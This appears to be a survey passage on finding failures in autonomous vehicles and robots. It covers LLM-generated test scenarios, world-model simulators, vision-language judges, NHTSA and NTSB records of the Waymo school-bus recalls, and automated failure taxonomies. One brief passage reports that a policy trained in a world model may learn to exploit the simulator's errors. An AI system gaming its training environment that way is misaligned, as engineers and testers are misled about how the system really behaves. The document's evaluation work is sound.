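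Chat2Scenic was compared with ChatScene and with NL2Scenic, which writes the whole program at once. All three used Gemini 3 Flash as the language model. For the programs that ran, a person scored how well the simulated scene matched the description.

| System | Programs that ran, out of 123 | Average match with the description | Match for road users and other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat2Scenic | 94 (76%) | 76% | 58% |
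| ChatScene | 37 (30%) | 37% | 8% |
| NL2Scenic | 20 (16%) | 67% | 33% |

Chat2Scenic is clearly the best of the three. Its scenes usually had the right road (91%) and weather (96%), but it did much worse on the objects, which the tested car has to react to. A tester who ran all its programs without checking them would often test a different situation from the one described. Gao and colleagues don't report how many failures the scenarios caused, and they leave feedback from the simulator to future work.

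A language model can use feedback to repair some broken output. In *Decoupled Intelligence* (2026), which generates traffic simulations, one round of repair raised the success rate on harder tasks from 30% to 50%, and a second round added nothing. On simple tasks, the first round lowered the success rate from 90% to 80%, because the model sometimes treated harmless warnings as serious errors.

A scenario can also run without being physically possible. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that language models produce scenarios with valid code but implausible content. Automatic checks can remove many of these. When *PlannerForge* (2026) modified existing scenarios, at least 94% of the results were physically valid, compared with 31% for an earlier method. Of the scenarios it generated, 20.0% led to collisions, compared with 6.1% for Scenario Factory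 2.0, an existing generator.

### When a language model revises the tests

In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), by Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, a language model also handles the revision. A cheaper model, the Student, writes ten scenarios at a time, each specifying where the other vehicles should be around the tested car and how fast they should go. A program rejects invalid output, CARLA runs the rest, and a collision counts as a failure. If collisions stop becoming more frequent or happening sooner, a stronger model, the Teacher, examines the recent results and gives the Student a new strategy, such as using one car to block the lane while another cuts in.

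The researchers compared Teach-to-Crash with ChatScene and with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions around the car. Collisions occurred in 91% of Teach-to-Crash's scenarios, 79% of PAFOT's and 64% of ChatScene's. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour than Teach-to-Crash (179 compared with 136), though its results varied more. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a language model searches this space better than a conventional algorithm.

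Ghazal and colleagues report 404 distinct failures per run. Their other figures imply about 408 collisions per run, so nearly every collision counted as distinct. This is because they compare scenarios by each vehicle's position and speed at each step, with positions on a nine-cell grid and speeds in bands of 10 miles per hour. Raising one car's speed from 29 to 31 miles per hour is enough to make a scenario distinct. All the scenarios consist of vehicles moving around the tested car on one motorway-style map, so more rounds of revision would never produce a school bus or a police officer directing traffic.

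Many of the collisions may still be useful to an engineer. The researchers call a collision avoidable if, at some point in the two seconds before impact, the car had either at least 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. By this rough test, 60% were avoidable when CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the car. That figure averages 40% and 80% under two speed policies, so it is a poor guide to what to expect from another system.

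### Simulators that generate what the sensors record

The methods so far rely on a simulator in which someone has modelled the roads, vehicles and animals. A generative world model, a neural network trained largely on video, removes that requirement. It predicts what a car's sensors would record next from what they have recorded so far and what the car does. The driving software receives the generated images and chooses an action, the model generates the next images, and the cycle repeats. Some developers use such a model for only part of the simulation. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes one that generates the camera images while conventional programs handle traffic and physics. NVIDIA has since renamed the model Cosmos-Dreams (*Patronus*, 2026).

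In *The Waymo World Model*, the robotaxi company Waymo (2026) announced a model that generates both camera images and lidar, the laser-scanner data its cars use to measure distance. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a general-purpose world model by Google DeepMind whose successor, *Genie 4*, is now available. Because Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, the Waymo model can produce situations that the company's cars have never recorded. The demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Engineers can change a scene with a written prompt, rearrange the road and other road users, or change the route the car took in a recorded drive. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with lidar.

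These demonstrations show that Waymo can generate such scenes. The announcement contains no measurements, so it doesn't show how closely generated runs match real ones, how often the model makes mistakes, or how many faults it has exposed in Waymo's software. A generated flood may look convincing on video but still include lidar returns that real water wouldn't produce.

Measurements of other world models give reason for caution. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compared two driving models, Vista and Epona, and found that the one with better images was worse at following the car's actions. They note that such models usually learn from recorded driving, which contains few examples of the unusual actions that faulty software might take. The model therefore has little data to predict from in the runs that matter most to a tester.

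In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared failures by running the same robot-control policies in seven world models and in a reference environment, either a conventional simulator or a real humanoid robot. In one example, the robot dropped a cloth in the reference run, but in the run generated by a world model it reached for the basket instead. Both runs failed, but an engineer who saw only the generated one would try to fix the robot's choice of target instead of its grip. On one set of simulated tasks, the world models' predictions of how often each type of failure occurred were off by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model.

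The same study also changed scenes slightly, for example by moving the basket, to find points where a policy went from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. In 95.2% of comparisons on those tasks, the world model understated the change in success rate. This is a serious weakness for falsification, because a tester could wrongly conclude that the policy still works when the basket is moved.

Searching for failures could also make false alarms more common. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists errors such as objects that vanish, jump to another place or pass through each other, and warns that a policy trained in a world model may learn to exploit them. A falsification search could exploit them too. If a generation error makes a pedestrian suddenly appear in front of the car, the collision gives a low robustness score, and the search will look for more runs like it.

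One response is to test the world model first. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searches for realistic starting states and actions that reliably lead a world model to wrong predictions. Oefinger and colleagues propose a series of requirements that a model should meet before its results are used as safety evidence. The model must respond to the car's actions, and its developers must state under what conditions and for how long a run it is valid. The developers must also be able to tell its errors from the driving software's, and finally show that its results match those from the real world. Oefinger and colleagues have so far tried only part of this on Vista and Epona.

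### Vision-language models as the test oracle

A new situation is useful only if the oracle can detect a failure in it. In the school bus example, the tester had to write a second formula for this. A vision-language model, which takes images or video as well as text, might make that formula unnecessary. *DriveJudge* (2026) includes a baseline in which such a model is shown a drive and scores it from 0 to 1 for how reasonable it is. The prompt mentions lane keeping, other road users, comfort and US traffic rules. It contains nothing specific to school buses, but a capable model could still give a low score to a car that drove past an extended stop arm.

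*VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these models judge simulated robot arms. It used 1,032 videos of tasks such as picking up an orange, half showing successful attempts and half showing failures. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether the robot had succeeded in each video, and rated how well it did the task by the rules that human assessors had followed.

Gemini correctly passed more of the successful runs, but GPT was more often right when it passed a run. GPT's strength matters more to a tester looking for failures, because an engineer will probably never see a failed run that the model passed. The models' confidence had little to do with whether they were right, so a tester can't use it to decide which runs a person should check. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

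In a small preliminary trial, Saurabh and colleagues also tried four open models, and all four passed every video. If half the videos show failures, an oracle that passes everything is right half the time and never finds a failure. Asking several models for a verdict may therefore not help, because they can all make the same mistake. Shared mistakes may be a greater risk when the tested system is itself built on a vision-language model. If neither the driving system nor the judge recognises a school bus's stop arm, the car will pass the bus and the judge will approve. VISOR didn't test whether the judge tends to miss the failures of systems similar to itself. That would require comparing its errors on related and unrelated systems, with people providing the correct verdicts.

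Formulas aren't a perfect standard either. *DriveCritic* (2025) examines cases where a common rule-based driving score differs from the judgment of human experts, and uses a vision-language model to choose between two possible paths for the car. It makes sense to use both kinds of oracle. A conventional simulator provides the exact distance between the car and the bus, so a formula can check that distance more reliably than a model can from video. The model can be used to look for problems that no formula covers.

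### How far this widens the search

These proposals come from what people have already written about driving, which can limit their usefulness. This matters less when a danger is well known and the tester has forgotten it, as with the school bus, than when the danger depends on the design of one machine. For example, a pilot's handbook wouldn't cover TaxiNet's trouble with the plane's own shadow.

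Some researchers therefore start from the tested system's own failures. In *From Failures to Learnable Worlds* (2026), a language model compares successful and failed runs of a navigation policy and suggests measurable features of the environment that might explain the failures. A program then compares the success rate when each feature is low with the rate when it is high, and discards the feature if the gap is too small. This removes explanations that merely sound plausible, but a feature can still pass because it tends to occur together with the real cause. In *SPHINX* (2026), a vision-language model examines what a driving policy was paying attention to when it failed and suggests why it failed. The system then builds new scenarios to probe the suspected weakness.

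Even a good proposal may be impossible to build in a conventional simulator. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method in which a language model lists unusual situations and a program then deletes those for which CARLA has no suitable objects. The scenario language in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) allows only cars and trucks as vehicles, and only straight roads, curved roads, junctions and T-junctions. A school bus would have to be represented as a truck, with no stop arm. World models avoid this limit but introduce the errors that WorldFailBench measured.

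Finding failures also takes more than naming the right situation. Waymo's announcement in February 2026 included the flooded cul-de-sac. The DoNews article *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026) reports that in May the company recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some couldn't avoid flooded parts of the road. A second recall in June covered 3,871 cars, some of which could enter closed roadworks on fast roads and keep driving at speed. Neither recall proves that the world model was at fault, since Waymo hasn't published which tests it ran. But floods and roadworks are familiar hazards that any language model could suggest. DoNews argues that even situations covered in training can cause new failures when they combine with a particular speed, traffic flow or temporary sign. Finding those combinations still requires searching over values within each situation.

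## What records of real-world failures contain and leave out

Waymo's roadworks recall followed failures on real roads, where no tester has to choose the hazards in advance. Records of such failures can therefore reveal kinds of situations that testers left out of a simulation's parameter space. Their contents depend on who has to report and which events must be reported, and companies keep the most detailed records private.

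| Record | Who makes it | What it holds | What is missing or private |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports | Companies named by the regulator | Crashes shortly after or during automated driving | Near misses, violations without a crash, mileage |
| California reports | Companies with a state permit | Collisions and, for test cars, human takeovers | The reasons in any detail |
| Recall filings | The manufacturer | Its account of a defect, the vehicles affected and the remedy | The data and tests behind that account |
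| Accident investigations | Independent investigators | A detailed reconstruction and a probable cause | All but a few incidents |
| Fleet logs | The company | Sensor data and the software's decisions | Nearly everything, unless the company shares it |
| Drone and robot logs | The machine's own software | Sensor readings, commands, changes of mode | Whatever the owner doesn't share |

### The US crash-reporting order

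The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A May 2026 notice, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), keeps them unchanged while the agency prepares a permanent regulation.

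The order applies to 106 named companies and covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag inflated, or if a self-driving car was involved and any vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company reports only crashes in which its car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. Companies file no monthly reports for cars with driver assistance, which a human must supervise.

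NHTSA counts an event as a crash only if there is a physical impact, but a car also counts as involved if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision. Some commenters asked NHTSA to also collect near misses and fleet mileage. It declined because this would create extra work for companies, and because it uses the reports as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies' safety.

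NHTSA publishes the reports but lets companies ask it to withhold three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative. A tester would want all three. The version helps show whether a later update has fixed the fault, and the narrative may be the only description of what happened. The public reports also leave out personal details. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one public report in which a Waymo car had stopped partly in a traffic lane in Austin, Texas, to drop off a passenger, and was in a collision with a passing bus. That report gives the time and the month but not the day or the street names.

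Companies quickly report the events that the order covers. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later. The order does not require such a report when a car illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone.

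### California's reports and aviation records

California requires companies that test automated cars to report collisions within ten days. It has also required yearly counts of disengagements, which occur when the software gives up control or a human driver takes over for safety. A company can lower its count by driving on easier roads or telling its drivers to intervene less, so the count is a poor measure of safety. The counts also haven't covered cars in commercial driverless service. In 2025 the state proposed replacing them with reports on system failures, stranded cars and hard braking.

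A 2024 California law comes closer to covering failures like the school-bus one. From July 2026, it lets police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but an officer still has to see the violation.

Pilots have long reported near misses, and they can do so in confidence through a system run by NASA, the US space agency. For small commercial drones, US rules require a report only after a serious injury or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The drone's own log can contain much more, but the owner decides whether to share it. ArduPilot, the control software from the bug study, records sensor readings, commands and flight modes, which can help an engineer trace a fault even if the drone didn't crash.

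### How the school-bus failure came to light

NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation on 17 October 2025 because of a news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta. On 22 September, the car had stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out, then driven around the front of the bus and along its other side, near children who were getting off. The opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025), lists only this incident, with no complaints from the public and no reports from Waymo. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

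Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that reached much of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

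Waymo's cars had stopped or were stopping for the school bus, but a rule against blocking buses overrode the rule to wait for them. In the hypothetical school-bus test, by contrast, the car might have missed the stop arm or had no rule to stop for it. The rule against blocking buses was not new, but Waymo knew of no such incidents caused by it before the prediction software changed. The previous release could therefore have passed every test with the same simulated bus.

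Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while analysing why cars were passing school buses more often. The company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. The district wanted Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. Waymo declined and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

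The district then reported another incident on 1 December. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* quotes the district's statement that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed. On 10 December Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions and 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour, all dated between 25 September and 14 November.

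### When the car asked a person

At least one later incident went wrong in a different way. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

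These preliminary findings suggest that fixing the software's priorities might not have prevented this incident. A simulation of the driving software alone couldn't produce it, because the wrong answer came from a person. To cover such failures, a tester would have to include the remote assistant in the system under test and let the search vary the assistant's answers.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take one to two years, by which time Waymo will probably have changed its software many times.

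### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said its fix was complete. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Reuters also reports six violations in Atlanta and 19 in Austin, where one car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

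Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). It also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

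The later incidents show that the fix didn't end the problem, though it may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete. The query came nearly a year after that, or perhaps 36 weeks excluding school holidays. If NHTSA's count covers the whole period and half the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate fell by about three quarters. If 80% came after it, the rate didn't fall at all. In its public document, NHTSA states only that a majority came after the fix, and it marks the total as confidential. Even with the total, an analyst would need to know how many school buses the cars met in each period to judge the fix's effect.

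Waymo's reply is hard to assess for a similar reason. A citation requires someone to notice the violation and pursue it. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph passing vehicles, so a district without such cameras would probably record fewer violations. Waymo's own monitoring detected the first incident that the company later linked to the fault, and that incident led to no citation.

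### Closed roads and dead traffic lights

Waymo also issued a recall over roadworks after its cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past signs closing motorway ramps and into construction zones in April and May 2026, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 because the lack of working traffic lights confused them (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). A stopped car that hits nobody does not have to appear in NHTSA's crash reports, even if it delays many people.

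### Tempe and San Francisco

Two earlier crashes show what a full investigation can add. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

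Uber's automated driving system never classified the woman its test car hit as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A list of failing speeds and distances wouldn't have revealed that omission, although a test with someone crossing outside a crosswalk might have exposed its effect. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and named Uber's weak safety procedures as a contributing factor.

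In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, but not when a person is under the car. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they respond after a crash.

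Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian after hitting her. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete reports, and in 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false one. A tester who relied on the early reports would have reproduced the first impact but missed the failure that led to the recall. NHTSA doesn't require independent verification of crash reports. It argues that verification would delay the reports, and that it can check them against police reports, complaints and news stories.

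### What the companies had simulated

These failures are semantic because they depend on what a stop arm or a closed ramp means. The public record doesn't support the conclusion that the companies' simulations missed them because parameter searches can't find such failures.

Waymo's recall filing mentions "successful validation" of the November fix without describing the tests. The company may have simulated school buses with the wrong behaviour, tested against a requirement that the failing runs met, or not simulated school buses at all. Or it may have judged a known failure too rare to delay a release. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only someone with access to Waymo's test records could tell which is right.

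Records from the road also can't show how often simulation succeeds. If a developer finds a failure in simulation and fixes it before release, it never appears in a crash report or a recall. The records include only failures left after testing, so simulation would look ineffective even if it had caught 99% of the semantic failures.

### Why failure counts are not failure rates

The school-bus figures differ by source. Austin's schools documented 19 violations, and Waymo's recall listed 12 citations. Bot Mutiny points out that NHTSA's later summary includes eight citations from the Austin district. A violation needn't lead to a citation, and the counts may cover different periods, so none of these figures is necessarily wrong. But dividing each one by the fleet's mileage gives a different rate.

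Mileage may also be the wrong thing to divide by. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in the nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use. Twelve citations over that distance is one per 1.5 million miles, but most of those miles involved no school bus. A useful rate would divide violations by the number of stopped school buses the cars met. It would also need a human rate for comparison, because human drivers pass stopped school buses too. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus at the same stop. Waymo's safety board considered human rates before it decided on the recall, but the filing doesn't give them.

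Changes in the reporting rules can look like changes in safety. Since June 2025, companies no longer have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits their stationary car and causes minor damage, so the number of reports could fall without any change in how the cars drive. Under the earlier rules, several companies might report the same crash, so counting reports could overstate the number of crashes. NHTSA says on its crash-data page that some companies had reported driver assistance as full automation, or the reverse.

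Rare failures take a lot of driving to appear. A failure that happens once in 100 million miles would occur about once a year in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. If the company replaces its software after nine weeks, there is an 84% chance that the failure won't occur in that version. Adding up miles across versions gives more data, but earlier miles may not reveal a new version's failures. In the September release, one change to the prediction software created a failure that Waymo hadn't seen in earlier driving.

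When a driverless car wrongly passes a school bus without hitting anyone, there may be no public record of it, and there is no driver to report the mistake. The company's logs can still contain the sensor data from that moment, as they did for the first incident Waymo linked to the fault. But a person or program has to recognise the event as a failure among millions of miles of ordinary driving.

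## Sorting failure logs into failure modes

Once a company has picked the failures out of its logs, it may have thousands of recordings and no list of what went wrong in them. Gupta and colleagues try to produce that list automatically. Their method takes unlabelled recordings, each with the moment of failure marked, and produces a failure taxonomy, which is a list of failure modes. Each entry has a name, a short description, keywords, the recordings that belong to it, and its frequency (its share of all the recordings). The method does not need the failure modes, or the number of them, to be specified in advance.

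### From recordings to categories

The method has four steps:

1. **Choose frames.** Most frames of a video look like the ones before them, and a model can take in only so many. The program starts at the frame where the failure happens and moves back in time until it reaches a frame that differs enough from the last one it kept. It keeps that frame and continues, then does the same forwards from the failure.
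2. **Explain each failure.** A vision-language model receives the frames, describes the scene and what the machine did, and infers a plausible cause.
3. **Group the explanations.** A language model rewords the clustering instructions in several ways, and each version produces its own taxonomy from all the explanations. The model then reconciles these drafts into one by merging overlapping categories and settling on names.
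4. **Assign the recordings.** A language model matches each explanation to the categories that suit it best. If none fits, it marks the recording as an outlier, which may be a rare or new kind of failure.

To compare frames, the program uses CLIP, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers. If $i$ is the last frame it kept, the next earlier one is

$$\max\{\, j < i \;:\; \mathrm{sim}(i,j) < \tau \,\},$$

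where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the similarity of the two lists and $\tau$ a threshold. When a robot stands still for ten seconds and then drops a pot, this keeps little of the wait and more of the drop.

The grouping uses explanations instead of images, so two crashes on very different streets can end up in the same category. For the same reason, wrong explanations lead to errors in the categories and their frequencies.

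### Kitchen robots

RoboFail is a public dataset with 100 videos of simulated robots failing at kitchen tasks and 30 videos of a real robot arm. Experts had recorded the reason for each failure and defined eight failure modes, so Gupta and colleagues could check every step against their labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the explanations, and OpenAI's o4-mini did the grouping and assigning. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

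A language model judged whether each explanation meant the same as the expert's. It accepted 76% of the explanations for the simulated videos and 57% for the real ones. With only 30 real videos, the true rate for real videos could be anywhere from about 37% to 75%. The frame selection seems to help, but on the real videos it produced only four more accepted explanations than the best fixed frame rate (17 against 13).

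To score the taxonomy built from the simulated failures, a language model rated how similar each of its $L$ categories was to each of the $N = 8$ expert ones. With $S_{ij}$ for the rating of category $i$ against expert category $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_i \max_j S_{ij}, \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_i S_{ij}.$$

Precision is low if the taxonomy contains categories that resemble nothing on the experts' list, and coverage is low if the taxonomy misses categories on that list. The reconciled taxonomy recovered all eight expert categories, for a coverage of 1, and had a precision of 0.92. The harmonic mean of the two, which the study calls alignment, was 0.958.

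The best alternative, which used BERTopic to group texts by topic and a language model to name the groups, scored 0.875. Single clustering runs of the new method averaged slightly less, 0.849, so its advantage comes from reconciling several runs.

The scoring is lenient, though. The alternative sorted the 100 failures into four groups, with names such as "Robot planning failures" and "Robot task failures". Gupta and colleagues rightly object that these names merge distinct causes, but the taxonomy still scored 0.875. A vague category can resemble several expert categories and get credit for each. The o4-mini model also helped to score the taxonomy it had built.

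The study reports an F1 score of 85.5% for the final step, matching individual failures to categories. F1 combines the share of the program's assignments that are correct with the share of all correct assignments that it finds. Choosing the category whose text was most similar to the explanation scored 32.4%.

A taxonomy can have the right categories but the wrong frequencies. Suppose 50 of 100 failures come from perception and 50 from control, and the model mislabels 40% of the perception failures as control failures but labels all the control failures correctly. The taxonomy will then show 30 perception failures and 70 control failures, and an engineer who fixes the most common problem first will start with control, even though perception causes just as many failures.

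### Crash videos and indoor navigation

There were no public logs of autonomous-vehicle failures, so Gupta and colleagues used dashcam videos of human drivers from the company Nexar. The method found categories such as rear-end collisions, right-of-way violations at intersections and unsafe lane changes. These closely match a list of pre-crash situations that the US Department of Transportation published in 2007. The researchers point out that the match emerged without predefined labels. But the language models' training data probably included that list or similar ones, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be from a program with no prior information about traffic.

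The study describes all 1,500 videos as collisions or near misses, but *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes 750 of them as normal driving. If those videos went through the method too, the model had to explain failures that never happened.

Moura and colleagues also kept only events in which a car or truck hit, or nearly hit, the front of the recording vehicle. They excluded pedestrians, cyclists, animals and stationary objects, so the frequencies in the taxonomy don't measure how common crashes with any of these are. The taxonomy still has a category for static obstacles. It may contain parked cars that passed the filter or events that the model misread, but confirming either would require watching the videos.

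Gupta and colleagues say their method works "without any human effort", but this excludes the work of selecting the recordings. A team at Nexar reviewed hundreds of thousands of videos to find these events, and ten people marked the time of each one. The cameras had saved the videos because of hard braking or sudden acceleration, so a car that passes a school bus at a steady speed wouldn't trigger a save.

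The third test used a robot that steers by camera through a simulated office building. The method grouped the runs that ended in a collision into categories such as thin protruding objects, featureless walls, glass doors and misjudged narrow gaps. Several of these matched causes that people had previously identified by hand. Unlike the crash videos, these recordings show failures of an autonomous system, though in a simulator.

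### Putting the categories to use

A taxonomy is more useful if it helps to prevent failures. Gupta and colleagues gave a vision-language model the latest camera images and asked it to warn of danger, with or without the list of failure modes. The table shows how early the warnings came, and the F1 scores for familiar conditions and for new ones (a different crash dataset or a different building). The trained classifiers learned from labelled examples of the familiar conditions.

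| Monitor | Driving: familiar | Driving: new | Driving: warning time | Robot: familiar | Robot: new | Robot: warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With failure modes | 71.4% | 77.9% | 0.61 s | 77.2% | 50.0% | 1.21 s |
| Without failure modes | 54.1% | 69.6% | 0.47 s | 67.4% | 40.5% | 0.76 s |
| Trained classifier | 65.3% | 25.2% | 0.51 s | 78.8% | 22.4% | 1.01 s |

The list of failure modes helped in every column, and the classifiers did badly in new conditions. But the driving scores are less impressive than they look. If half of the test videos showed crashes or near misses, as in the full Nexar dataset, a monitor that flagged every video would have an F1 score of 67%. The warning also leaves little room to stop, since a car at 15 metres per second covers about 9 metres in 0.61 seconds.

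The researchers also used the taxonomy to help decide where to collect more training data for the office robot. They looked for parts of the building with features such as blank walls and thin objects, collected 40,000 extra samples there, and retrained the robot. Its failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. Collecting the same number of samples evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%.

This is good evidence that targeted data is better than untargeted data for this robot, but not that the targeting needed a taxonomy. The researchers didn't test whether collecting the same number of samples around the places where the robot had crashed, without naming any causes, would have worked as well. For TaxiNet, the system that steers a plane along a runway, knowing which stretch of runway caused trouble was enough to choose extra training images. Naming the causes should matter more when the robot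 moves to another building, where the old crash locations are useless but blank walls are still a problem.

### Models trained to explain robot failures

Other researchers define the failure types in advance and train a model to identify them. In *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected ViFailback, a dataset of 5,202 recordings of a real two-armed robot, 4,545 of which show failures. People labelled each failure as one of four types: a bad plan, a wrong gripper position, a gripper that opened or closed wrongly, or human interference. A model trained on this dataset identified the type correctly in 90.8% of test cases, compared with 40.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

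That is a poor result for the model that wrote the taxonomy study's explanations, since guessing among four types would be right about a quarter of the time. The tests differ, because the taxonomy study also gave Gemini the kitchen robot's planned actions. But *FailSafe* (2025) found a similar weakness in simulation, where GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were reasonably good at noticing failures but named the specific failure correctly less than 20% of the time.

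ViFailback's score may not carry over to other robots or tasks. Its training data covered 95 of the dataset's 100 tasks, so at least 17 of the 22 test tasks also appeared in training. A person was steering the robot by remote control in 96% of the recordings, and an autonomous robot may fail in other ways. The model also has to choose among four failure types, so it can't identify a new type.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) create failures from successful runs instead of collecting them. They alter the plan or the robot's movements, or pair a recording with an instruction that it doesn't match. A model trained on about 31,000 examples then classifies a plan or an action as a success or a failure. On RoboFail, it classified 86% of actions correctly, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. For plans, the figures were 70% and 67%, a difference of one case out of 30. The model could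 help a company pick failures out of its logs, but it checks one recording at a time and doesn't show which failures recur.

### Searching driving logs by description

A company that already suspects a failure mode can search its logs for more examples. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) is a benchmark for this kind of search, with 10,000 written descriptions and 1,000 driving logs of 15 to 20 seconds each. In the paper's best method, a language model turns a description such as "cars accelerating while changing lanes" into a short program built from existing functions for finding cars, acceleration and lane changes. The program runs on the paths of all the objects that the car's sensors tracked.

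The errors are often small logical mistakes. When the researchers used a language model to write programs and matching descriptions for the benchmark, it sometimes reversed a relation, turning "bicycles in front of the car" into a car in front of bicycles. The method also fails if the description includes something no function covers, such as the weather.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, address both problems. Their system runs each program on real logs, summarises the results, and has the language model correct the program. A vision-language model checks details that paths don't show, such as the state of a traffic light. The system also rewords each description before writing the program, under rules that forbid swapping in near-synonyms, such as "parked" for "stopped".

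The top three teams in the 2026 challenge reached a balanced accuracy of 76% to 81% in deciding whether a log contained the described event. Balanced accuracy averages the share of matching logs that the search finds and the share of other logs that it correctly rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

An accuracy of 80% is far too low for finding rare events. If 1,000 out of a million logs contain the event, a search that is right 80% of the time, both on logs that contain it and on logs that don't, returns 800 real examples and 199,800 false ones. A reviewer would have to watch about 250 clips to find one real example.

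Waymo combined automatic search with human review to build a public dataset of difficult driving situations (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Rules and a multimodal language model reduced 6.4 million miles of driving to 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept 30% of that. The dataset has 4,021 clips in 11 categories, including construction, cyclists and debris on the road.

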